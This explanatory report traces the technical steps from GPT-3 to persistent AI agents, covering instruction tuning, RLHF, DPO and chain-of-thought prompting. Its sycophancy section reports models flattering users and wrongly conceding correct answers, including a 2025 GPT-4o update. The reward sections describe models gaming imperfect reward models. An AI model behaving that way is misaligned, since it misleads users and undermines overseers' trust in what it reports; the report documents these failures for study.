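# From GPT-3 to persistent AI agents: the technical steps and how they combine

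## What GPT-3 could do and why it was not an agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model picks an action, such as running a search or editing a file, and ordinary software carries it out and reports the result. By late 2026, agents work on some tasks for hours, and some agents start work without a message from a user. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents that are idle most of the time. They start up when a timer or outside event triggers them, save information about what happened, and then go idle again.

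The models inside persistent AI agents descend from GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. GPT-3 only produced more text from the text it was given. Later systems kept most of its design, and nearly everything they added makes up for a specific limitation of GPT-3.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word usually takes one token, and a rare name may take several. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, puts the average at about 0.7 words per token. The model receives each token as a unit, without the letters inside it. This is probably one reason why GPT-3 failed more than 99% of the time when it was given a word spelled backwards and asked for the original.

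Training consists of guessing. The model takes in a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training lowers this quantity:

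loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token, given the tokens before it. A token adds almost nothing to the loss when p is near 1 and a lot when p is near 0. On a standard test text, the Penn Treebank, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, meaning that on average it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The best earlier result without training on that text was 35.8. A model trained only this way is called a base model.

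The base model writes text by running once for each token, so a 200-token passage takes 200 runs. Each run produces probabilities for the next token, and software picks either the most likely token or a random one, weighted by the probabilities. The model then runs again on the text with that token added.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account on each run. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,400 words, and both the prompt (the text that a user supplies) and the model's continuation had to fit in it. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token, so a language model can draw only on the text in its window and on its weights, which hold what it learned in training.

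GPT-3 differed from earlier models mainly in size. Its design closely followed GPT-2's, but it had 175 billion parameters arranged in 96 layers, ten times more than any comparable earlier model. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the mix, and the rest came from books, English Wikipedia and a more selective set of web pages.

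### Learning from the prompt

Before GPT-3, the usual way to make a language model do a particular job was fine-tuning: collect thousands of labelled examples and go on training until the weights suit the task. Brown and colleagues left the weights alone and put a handful of examples in the prompt. For translation, such a prompt could look like this:

```
cheese => fromage
bread => pain
apple =>
```

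If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with "apple", the most likely continuation is the French word for apple, so a model that only continues text ends up translating. Picking up a task from the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. A prompt with several examples is "few-shot", a prompt with one is "one-shot", and a prompt with only an instruction is "zero-shot". The examples don't change the model's weights, so they have no effect once they are removed from the prompt.

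*A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the procedure formally. Let x be a question and C a context that contains worked examples and perhaps an instruction. The model gives each candidate answer y a score f(y, C, x), and the prediction is the candidate with the highest score. The model's parameters do not change, and all the information about the task is in C.

Examples in the prompt improved GPT-3's accuracy, but the gain varied a lot by task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. On WebQuestions, another question set, accuracy rose from 14.4% with no examples to 41.5% with several. GPT-3 answered from its weights alone, with no documents to consult. Even its lowest TriviaQA score beat the 60.5% of the best earlier model that Brown and colleagues compared under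 the same restriction, which had been fine-tuned for question answering.

Examples help partly by showing what sort of answer the user wants. The LAMBADA test requires a model to predict the last word of a passage, but a model that merely continues text has no indication that exactly one word should follow. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4% with several fill-in-the-blank examples in the prompt. A single example lowered it to 72.5%, perhaps because one case isn't enough to establish the pattern.

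It is less clear whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it met in training. Brown and colleagues thought that the answer differed from task to task. Translation must come from training, but some of their word puzzles are unlikely to occur much in ordinary text. When GPT-3 had to recover a word that had stray punctuation and spaces inserted between its letters, its accuracy rose from 8% with no examples to 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Dong and colleagues still describe the mechanism as unclear. They also report that results depend on which examples the prompt contains and on their order, which makes in-context learning an awkward way to control a system that other people will rely on.

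### What was missing

OpenAI (2020) sold access to GPT-3 as a "text in, text out" service that would try to match the pattern of the prompt. Text that matches the pattern of a prompt often doesn't follow the instruction in it. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, reports an example from the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike. Given the prompt "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", GPT-3 might well produce more requests of the same kind, about climate change or the big bang, without ever explaining the moon landing. This is a plausible prediction because the prompt could easily come from a list of similar requests, and training favours the likely continuation whether or not it helps anyone. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) likewise explains that GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text rather than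 to do what the user wants.

Brown and colleagues ran into the problem when they tried to generate news articles. Given only an opening sentence, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and continued with invented replies. Putting three sample articles in the prompt fixed this, and people then identified which short articles came from GPT-3 with 52% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The model could write a convincing article, but users lacked a dependable way to ask for one. A bigger model wouldn't have solved this by itself, according to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their paper describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3 that was trained to follow instructions.

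GPT-3 was also limited in how much computation it could apply to a problem. To produce each token, it uses the same 96 layers and all 175 billion parameters. This takes about two elementary operations per parameter, or some 350 billion operations per token. A longer prompt increases that figure somewhat, but a harder question does not. If the model has to answer immediately, it must solve the whole problem within that fixed amount of computation, without writing out intermediate steps.

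In arithmetic tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-3 was given examples in the prompt and got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit additions and only 9–10% of five-digit additions. Memorised answers can't explain much of its success, because the researchers found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data. When GPT-3 got an answer wrong, it had often failed to carry a one.

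This is only indirect evidence for the fixed budget, because long sums are also rarer in ordinary text and tokenization can split long numbers awkwardly. Those explanations apply less well to another test in the same set, which used only single-digit numbers in problems such as 9 × (7 + 5). GPT-3 solved 21.3% of these problems. The model has to compute 12 before it can get 108, and the test's question-and-answer format gave it no room to write the 12 down. Chain-of-thought prompting later let models write out intermediate results like this before answering.

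GPT-3 also couldn't act on anything. If it wrote a command to delete a file, nothing happened until a person copied the command into a terminal and ran it. It couldn't test a program by running it or look anything up, and the Common Crawl pages in its training data dated from 2016 to 2019.

GPT-3's memorized knowledge could make up for its lack of retrieval on popular trivia, but not on detailed facts. Brown and colleagues compared it with a much smaller system that could retrieve passages from 21 million documents. GPT-3 scored higher on TriviaQA, by 71.2% to 68.0%, but lower on Natural Questions, which lean towards fine-grained facts from Wikipedia, by 29.9% to 44.5%.

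GPT-3 also kept nothing from one call to the next. Each request started from the same weights plus whatever text came with it, so a user's correction had no effect on later requests unless the new prompt included it. Chat programs hide this by resending the whole conversation with every message. That works until the conversation outgrows the window, which for GPT-3 was about 1,400 words. Even within the window, GPT-3 tended to lose coherence. Brown and colleagues noted that its longer passages sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves. A task that takes hours, or resumes days later, needs a record kept outside the model.

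### Agents and the agent loop

People have long argued over what "agent" means. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, quotes a 1994 complaint that the question embarrasses researchers who work on agents. *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, still finds no universally accepted definition. It cites a February 2026 OECD report, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which lists about ten definitions and picks out the features that existing definitions mention most often.

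Some definitions of an agent describe a system's properties. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which explains the method behind an academic survey of 30 commercial systems, looks for autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and enough generality to handle vague instructions. Engineers tend to define agents by how they run. Willison, a software developer who once gathered 211 definitions from people on Twitter, settled on a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs the sequence of steps, from workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence in advance and the model fills in the steps.

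This report uses the engineers' sense of "agent" because it helps in following the technical steps. In this sense, an agent is a model run in an agent loop, where its output determines the next steps and when to stop. For example, suppose the task is to repair a program that fails a test. The model receives the task and outputs a request to open a file. Software opens the file and adds its contents to the context. The model then outputs a request to change one line. The software makes the change, runs the test and adds any error message to the context. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or the software reaches a preset limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

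GPT-3 was not an agent by this standard, though a programmer in 2020 could have run it in a loop, using a script that scanned its output for commands, ran them and pasted the results into the next prompt. But GPT-3 might have answered an instruction with more instructions. It would have had to choose most actions without working anything out first, and the whole history of the job, including error messages, would have had to fit in 1,400 words. Mistakes in one round also become part of the next prompt, so a loop is worth building only with a fairly reliable model.

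### Rewards, and a map of what came next

Brown and colleagues partly anticipated the remedy. They wrote that useful language systems "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions" than as making predictions, and one of the directions they proposed was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it tries. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A reward is a number that measures how well things went, and an episode is one complete attempt. For a program that learns chess, the policy picks moves, an episode is a game, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training plays many games and shifts the policy towards the moves that led to higher rewards. When the learner is a language model, the model itself is the policy, the situation is the text in its context window, and each action is a token or,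 at a coarser grain, a whole request to use a tool. Next-token prediction supplies a correct answer at every position in the text, whereas a reward may come only once, at the end, and may grade only the result. A model can therefore discover solutions that nobody wrote down for it, but it can also discover ways to score well without doing what its designers intended.

Several of the advances in the table below work around a limit of GPT-3 without removing it. A model that writes out its reasoning uses more computation before it answers because it writes many more tokens, but the computation per token stays about the same. To give a model a "memory", software stores text and puts it back in the context window later, since the model itself still keeps nothing between calls.

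| What GPT-3 lacked | Advance | Date | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Training on human preferences | 2022 | Rewards outputs that people are likely to prefer; OpenAI made the resulting models its default that January |
| Computation to match the problem | Chain of thought | 2022 | The model writes intermediate steps before its answer |
| Computation to match the problem | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 2024–25 | Rewards long reasoning that ends in a correct result |
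| Effects outside its own text | Function calling | 2023 | A declared format in which the model asks software to act |
| Effects outside its own text | The agent loop | 2022–23 | Results return to the context, and the model chooses again |
| Effects outside its own text | Training inside the loop | 2025 | Rewards whole attempts that include the use of tools |
| Anything kept between calls | Context and memory management | 2023–25 | Summaries and stored notes carry long tasks past the window's limit |
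| Anything kept between calls | Persistence | 2026 | Anthropic's always-on agents put stored state, timers and events around the same loop |

The dates are approximate and mark when each advance became prominent. Researchers had tried most of the ideas earlier on a smaller scale. Anthropic calls even the 2026 interest in always-on agents, the newest row, a resurgence.

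## Training on human preferences

GPT-3 often continued an instruction instead of carrying it out, because its training favoured likely text over useful text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. People can't judge every output in a long training run, so they compare a limited number, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

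Christiano and colleagues developed the method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) for simulated robots and Atari games. Human judgement was cheap to collect, since 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Researchers then applied the method to language models, first for writing summaries and later, in WebGPT, for answering questions with a web browser. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the full range of instructions that OpenAI's customers wrote. OpenAI used the same approach for conversation in ChatGPT, which it released that November.

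### How InstructGPT learned from comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test, and trained InstructGPT in three steps.

First, the contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, showing the kind of answer the model should give. Some prompts came from customers trying early versions of the model. The contractors made up others because people rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, much as it had learned to predict web pages.

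In the second step, the contractors ranked outputs. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they put between four and nine model outputs in order from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so one task yields many comparisons. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score, in place of token probabilities. Its training lowered this quantity:

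loss = −(1 / C(K,2)) · E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

x is the prompt, y_w is the output the contractor preferred, y_l is the other output, and r is the score. K is the number of outputs in the ranking, C(K,2) is the number of pairs among them, and E is an average over the data. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

Suppose a contractor prefers output A to output B, and the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the contractor had chosen B, the gap would be −1, the predicted probability of that choice would be 27%, and the loss would be 1.31. Training would then push the two scores nearly three times as hard. Adding 5 to every score would change nothing, because the loss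 depends only on the gap.

The reward model can't be much more consistent than the people it learns from. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72% of the time and those of other contractors 70% of the time.

The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts, with no human labels at all. An episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one score. Training ran for 256,000 episodes and maximised this objective:

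objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(z) ]

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model produced in the first step, π_SFT. It is based on the log ratio of the response's probability under the model in training, π_RL, to its probability under π_SFT. The average of this log ratio over responses from the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

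InstructGPT used a β of only 0.02, but the penalty can still be large because the log ratio adds up over a response. If training has made each token of a 200-token response twice as likely, the log ratio is 200 × 0.69, or about 139, and the penalty is 2.8 points. The response then has to score 2.8 points higher to offset the penalty, a gap at which the reward model predicts a 94% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring response. The penalty exists because the reward model was trained only on outputs from models close to the starting one, and its scores for very different text are unreliable.

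The maximising algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round the model answered 512 prompts. Another network, the value function, estimated how much reward to expect, and PPO made the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely. PPO also limits how much the model changes within a round. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its value when the model wrote the response, PPO removes the incentive to move it further in that direction. The drift penalty restrains the total change over the whole run.

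The last term of the objective, in which z is a piece of GPT-3's original training text, counters a side effect. Without it, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), picking the plausible ending of a passage (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added next-token prediction to the training, with eight pieces of original text for every episode and a weight γ of 27.8. This reduced all the declines and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. Raising β instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

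### What the training changed

Contractors preferred the outputs of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons. They still preferred it in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Two of the researchers had competed to find the best such prompt. On closed tasks, such as summarising a user's text, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained invented content, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

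Some judges in these comparisons had also supplied rankings used to train the model, which could have biased the result. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a separate group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The preferences still came from a small, mostly English-speaking group following OpenAI's written instructions.

In one example from the InstructGPT paper, GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT began the story. More than 96% of InstructGPT's post-training data was in English and very little concerned code, yet the model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs. It had apparently learned something about following instructions that extended beyond the tasks in its data.

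The variety of the data probably mattered too. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Such collections lean towards classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

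InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered theories. It also had trouble with instructions that contained several constraints, a serious weakness for an agent that has to follow many rules. Its obedience also had a drawback, since it wrote more offensive text than GPT-3 when told to do so.

### Instructions and the chat format

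Later agents benefited mainly because developers could state a task in a sentence or two, without using part of the context window for worked examples. Agents also have to output their actions in a format that software can read, so they are much easier to build on a model that follows formatting instructions.

InstructGPT dealt with single requests, and only about 8% of the prompts in its ranking data were chat. A conversation needs a way to mark who wrote each turn. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) labels each turn "Human" or "Assistant". Later chat formats usually have three roles: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the request, and assistant for the model's reply.

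Before each run, software joins these messages into one sequence of tokens, with special markers where each message begins and ends. The sequence stops just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Post-training trains the model to write a reply and then output an end marker. The software then returns the turn to the user. The end marker gives the model a dependable place to stop, which GPT-3 lacked.

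Agents reuse the same structure. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, Lambert shows system messages that also list the tools a model may call, and an additional role for the tools' results. However, the roles are only tokens in the single stream the model receives. The model's tendency to obey the system message, or to treat a pasted document as material to read rather than instructions to follow, comes from training and can fail.

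### Optimising the stand-in too far

A reward model only estimates what people want, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward responses that the estimate overrates. InstructGPT is probably a mild example. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedges like this because they told contractors to reward modesty about uncertain matters, and the reward model learned to give hedging high scores in general.

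Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgements than they could buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold scores. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model and used them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

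The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the results:

- choosing the best of n samples: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β isn't the weight of the drift penalty). In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one, while the language model's weights stay the same. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose this curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

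Larger reward models and more comparisons each raised gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The drift penalty helped less than its role in InstructGPT suggests. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their judge was also a model, so the exact curves may not hold for human judgement. Still, a similar rise and fall would be expected from any imperfect stand-in.

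### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the best-known fault linked to preference training. A sycophantic model agrees with a user when it ought to correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

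The obvious explanation is that people prefer to hear that they are right, so the reward model learns to reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 15,000 human comparisons, using GPT-4 to tag each pair of responses on 23 features. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful responses.

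A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the preference for agreeable responses is weaker still. It separates justified from unjustified agreement, since a model should agree with a user who is right. In three datasets of human choices, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome. Much of the preference occurred where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which are the worrying cases, results differed between datasets. Voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators in a five-country project slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

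A small tilt in the data can still have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a known result about the objective that combines a reward with a drift penalty. Its ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by an exponential of its reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, β is again the weight of the drift penalty, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its responses and corrects it in the rest, and the reward model scores each endorsement 1 point above each correction. With β = 1, the share of endorsements rises to 40%. With β = 0.5, which allows more drift, it rises to 65%.

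Weak optimisation increases sycophancy if endorsements get a higher reward on average than corrections do. When optimisation is strong, the highest-scoring responses dominate, so a few very persuasive endorsements can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing responses to keep sycophancy at its original level. In the example, the penalty is 1 point. Applying it requires recognising which prompts contain a false claim, which is often the hard part.

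In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The model had done well in automated tests and trial users had liked it, but a few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

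Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished releases, on multiple-choice questions. Base models already leaned towards an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and leaned further if that person was a professor. When someone objected to a correct answer without giving a reason, base models mostly kept the answer, but every model with post-training gave in more often than its base model. The increase began with supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference training reduced the tendency to give in for the Tülu 3 family of models, while for the OLMo 2 family the tendency increased at every stage.

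The details of a training recipe seem to matter more than whether it includes human preferences. The models in the main tests had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger reasoning models may behave differently. Sycophancy can also arise after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points across 14 models. This is a concern for any system that stores information about its user. All of this evidence comes from chat, and behavior learned there may not carry over unchanged to agents.

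### Preference training without a reward model

RLHF is awkward to run. It keeps several large models in memory, has to generate new text throughout training, and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, uses the formula for π* above. Solving it for the reward gives:

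r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) would be very expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the loss for a reward model uses only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) therefore cancels out, which leaves a loss that applies directly to the language model π:

loss = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

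The language model now acts as its own reward model, scoring each response by how much more likely it has become since the start of training. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowered that of the other by 5. The scores then differ by 0.1 × 10 = 1, which gives the same 73% prediction and 0.31 loss as before. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The update is larger when the model scores the pair in the wrong order, and without this weighting the model could degenerate.

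On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to a human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. These experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters. DPO can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes the same rise and fall in methods that have no reward model.

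### Feedback from AI and written principles

Another variant replaces some of the human labellers with a model. Anthropic's earlier assistants had learned from human labels to avoid harm, but they often became evasive because the labellers rewarded refusals to engage. Bai and colleagues instead wrote about ten principles, a "constitution", and had a model apply them. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. Repeating this several times produces better answers for supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, a model reads pairs of responses and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF.

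The data on helpfulness still came from human comparisons, and AI judgements replaced them only for harmlessness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. Developers can also change the aims by editing a short list instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

The wording of the principles therefore matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO to train a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge. Instructions that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness raised the model's inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with instructions that played them down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause problems, and randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. AI feedback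 can therefore introduce sycophancy that no human labeller asked for, though the effect here was modest.

### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, human preference was one of several rewards. OpenAI says it updated ChatGPT's models that year with supervised fine-tuning on good responses, written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from many sources. These rewards covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. Some open models, such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, follow a similar order, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a final stage.

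Lambert wrote in 2026 that preference tuning "still works, but is less popular today" for training models to use tools. For this training, leading developers now put most of their effort into reinforcement learning on feedback from the environment, such as whether a program passes its tests. A person comparing two replies can judge whether they are clear and follow the instruction, but will struggle to tell which of two long programs contains a bug. A test can often show this immediately, and its result doesn't depend on how confidently each program is explained.

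## Chain-of-thought prompting

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Preference training made models far better at following instructions, but like GPT-3, they still did a fixed amount of computation per token. Writing out steps works around that limit because the model can use the earlier steps in its context window when it computes each new token.

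### Worked examples that include the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed only the examples in a few-shot prompt. In an ordinary prompt, each example is a question followed by its answer. For example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the answer is given as 11, without any working. The prompt then asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 instead of 9.

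In the chain-of-thought version, the tennis-ball example shows the steps before the answer: 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Given the same cafeteria question, the model this time wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is the correct answer.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 56.9% of the problems, compared with 17.9% when the examples contained only answers. The best earlier result was 55%, from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions. Wei and colleagues wrote the eight solutions by hand and did not change the model's weights.

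Chain-of-thought prompting helped more on problems with more steps. On problems that need a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without it. On a set of multi-step problems, its score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains, and the method lowered the GSM8K score of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters from 4.0% to 2.4%. The threshold was not sharp, since the score of PaLM with 62 billion parameters rose from 9.6% to 29.9%. It also no longer holds, because in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues found that written reasoning strongly improved the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on three difficult classification tasks.

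### Which part of the chain helps

Wei and colleagues tested several possible explanations for these gains by altering the examples. They ran most of these tests on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, because larger models were expensive to query. MAWPS is a set of mostly easier maths problems. In the coin test, a coin starts heads up, people flip it or don't, and the model has to answer whether it is still heads up.

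| What the examples contain | GSM8K | MAWPS | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | – |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 99.6% |

The chain seems to do more than produce the equation to solve. Writing only an equation before the answer helped on MAWPS but not on GSM8K, where turning the question into an equation is much of the difficulty. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA wrote only an equation, it produced 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes 25% of the minutes instead of adding 25% to the points. The expression happens to equal 9, the correct total, but the model answered 6. With a full chain, it calculated 5 points for the second period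 and a total of 9.

The dots test whether extra tokens are enough by themselves to improve accuracy. The model produced a row of dots as long as the equation for the problem, so it ran more times before answering but wrote down nothing useful. Accuracy barely changed, which rules out the extra tokens alone as the cause of the gain, at least in that quantity.

Worked examples didn't help when their reasoning came after the answer. If they worked only by prompting the model to use relevant knowledge, they should have helped wherever the reasoning appeared. The model has to write the steps first so that its answer can depend on them.

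The wording of the steps also matters. On the coin test, accuracy was 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's. Of 50 wrong answers from LaMDA on GSM8K, 46% came from chains that were nearly right, with errors such as a miscalculation or a missing step. When ordinary software redid the arithmetic, LaMDA's score rose from 14.3% to 17.8%, an early sign that tools could improve a model's results.

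### Scratchpads

Models had written out intermediate steps before, but through training instead of prompting. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, gave models a "scratchpad", a stretch of text for intermediate results. They wanted to get around the fixed amount of computation without changing the model's design. For 29 + 57, a simplified scratchpad looks like this:

```
9 + 7 = 16       write 6, carry 1
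2 + 5 + 1 = 8    write 8, carry 0
answer: 86
```

When GPT-3 got a sum wrong, it had often missed a carry. With a scratchpad, the model writes the carries down. The researchers fine-tuned models of up to 1 billion parameters to add numbers of one to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. The models failed completely on these longer sums without a scratchpad, but with one they improved steadily as model size increased.

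Scratchpads also helped models evaluate polynomials, raising accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1% when models were given examples in the prompt and from 31.8% to 50.7% when they were fine-tuned. In a harder test, models had to predict the output of short Python programs, with the scratchpad recording each line executed and the value of every variable. The best scratchpad model got all the test cases right for 26.6% of the programs, compared with 10.3% for a model that predicted outputs directly.

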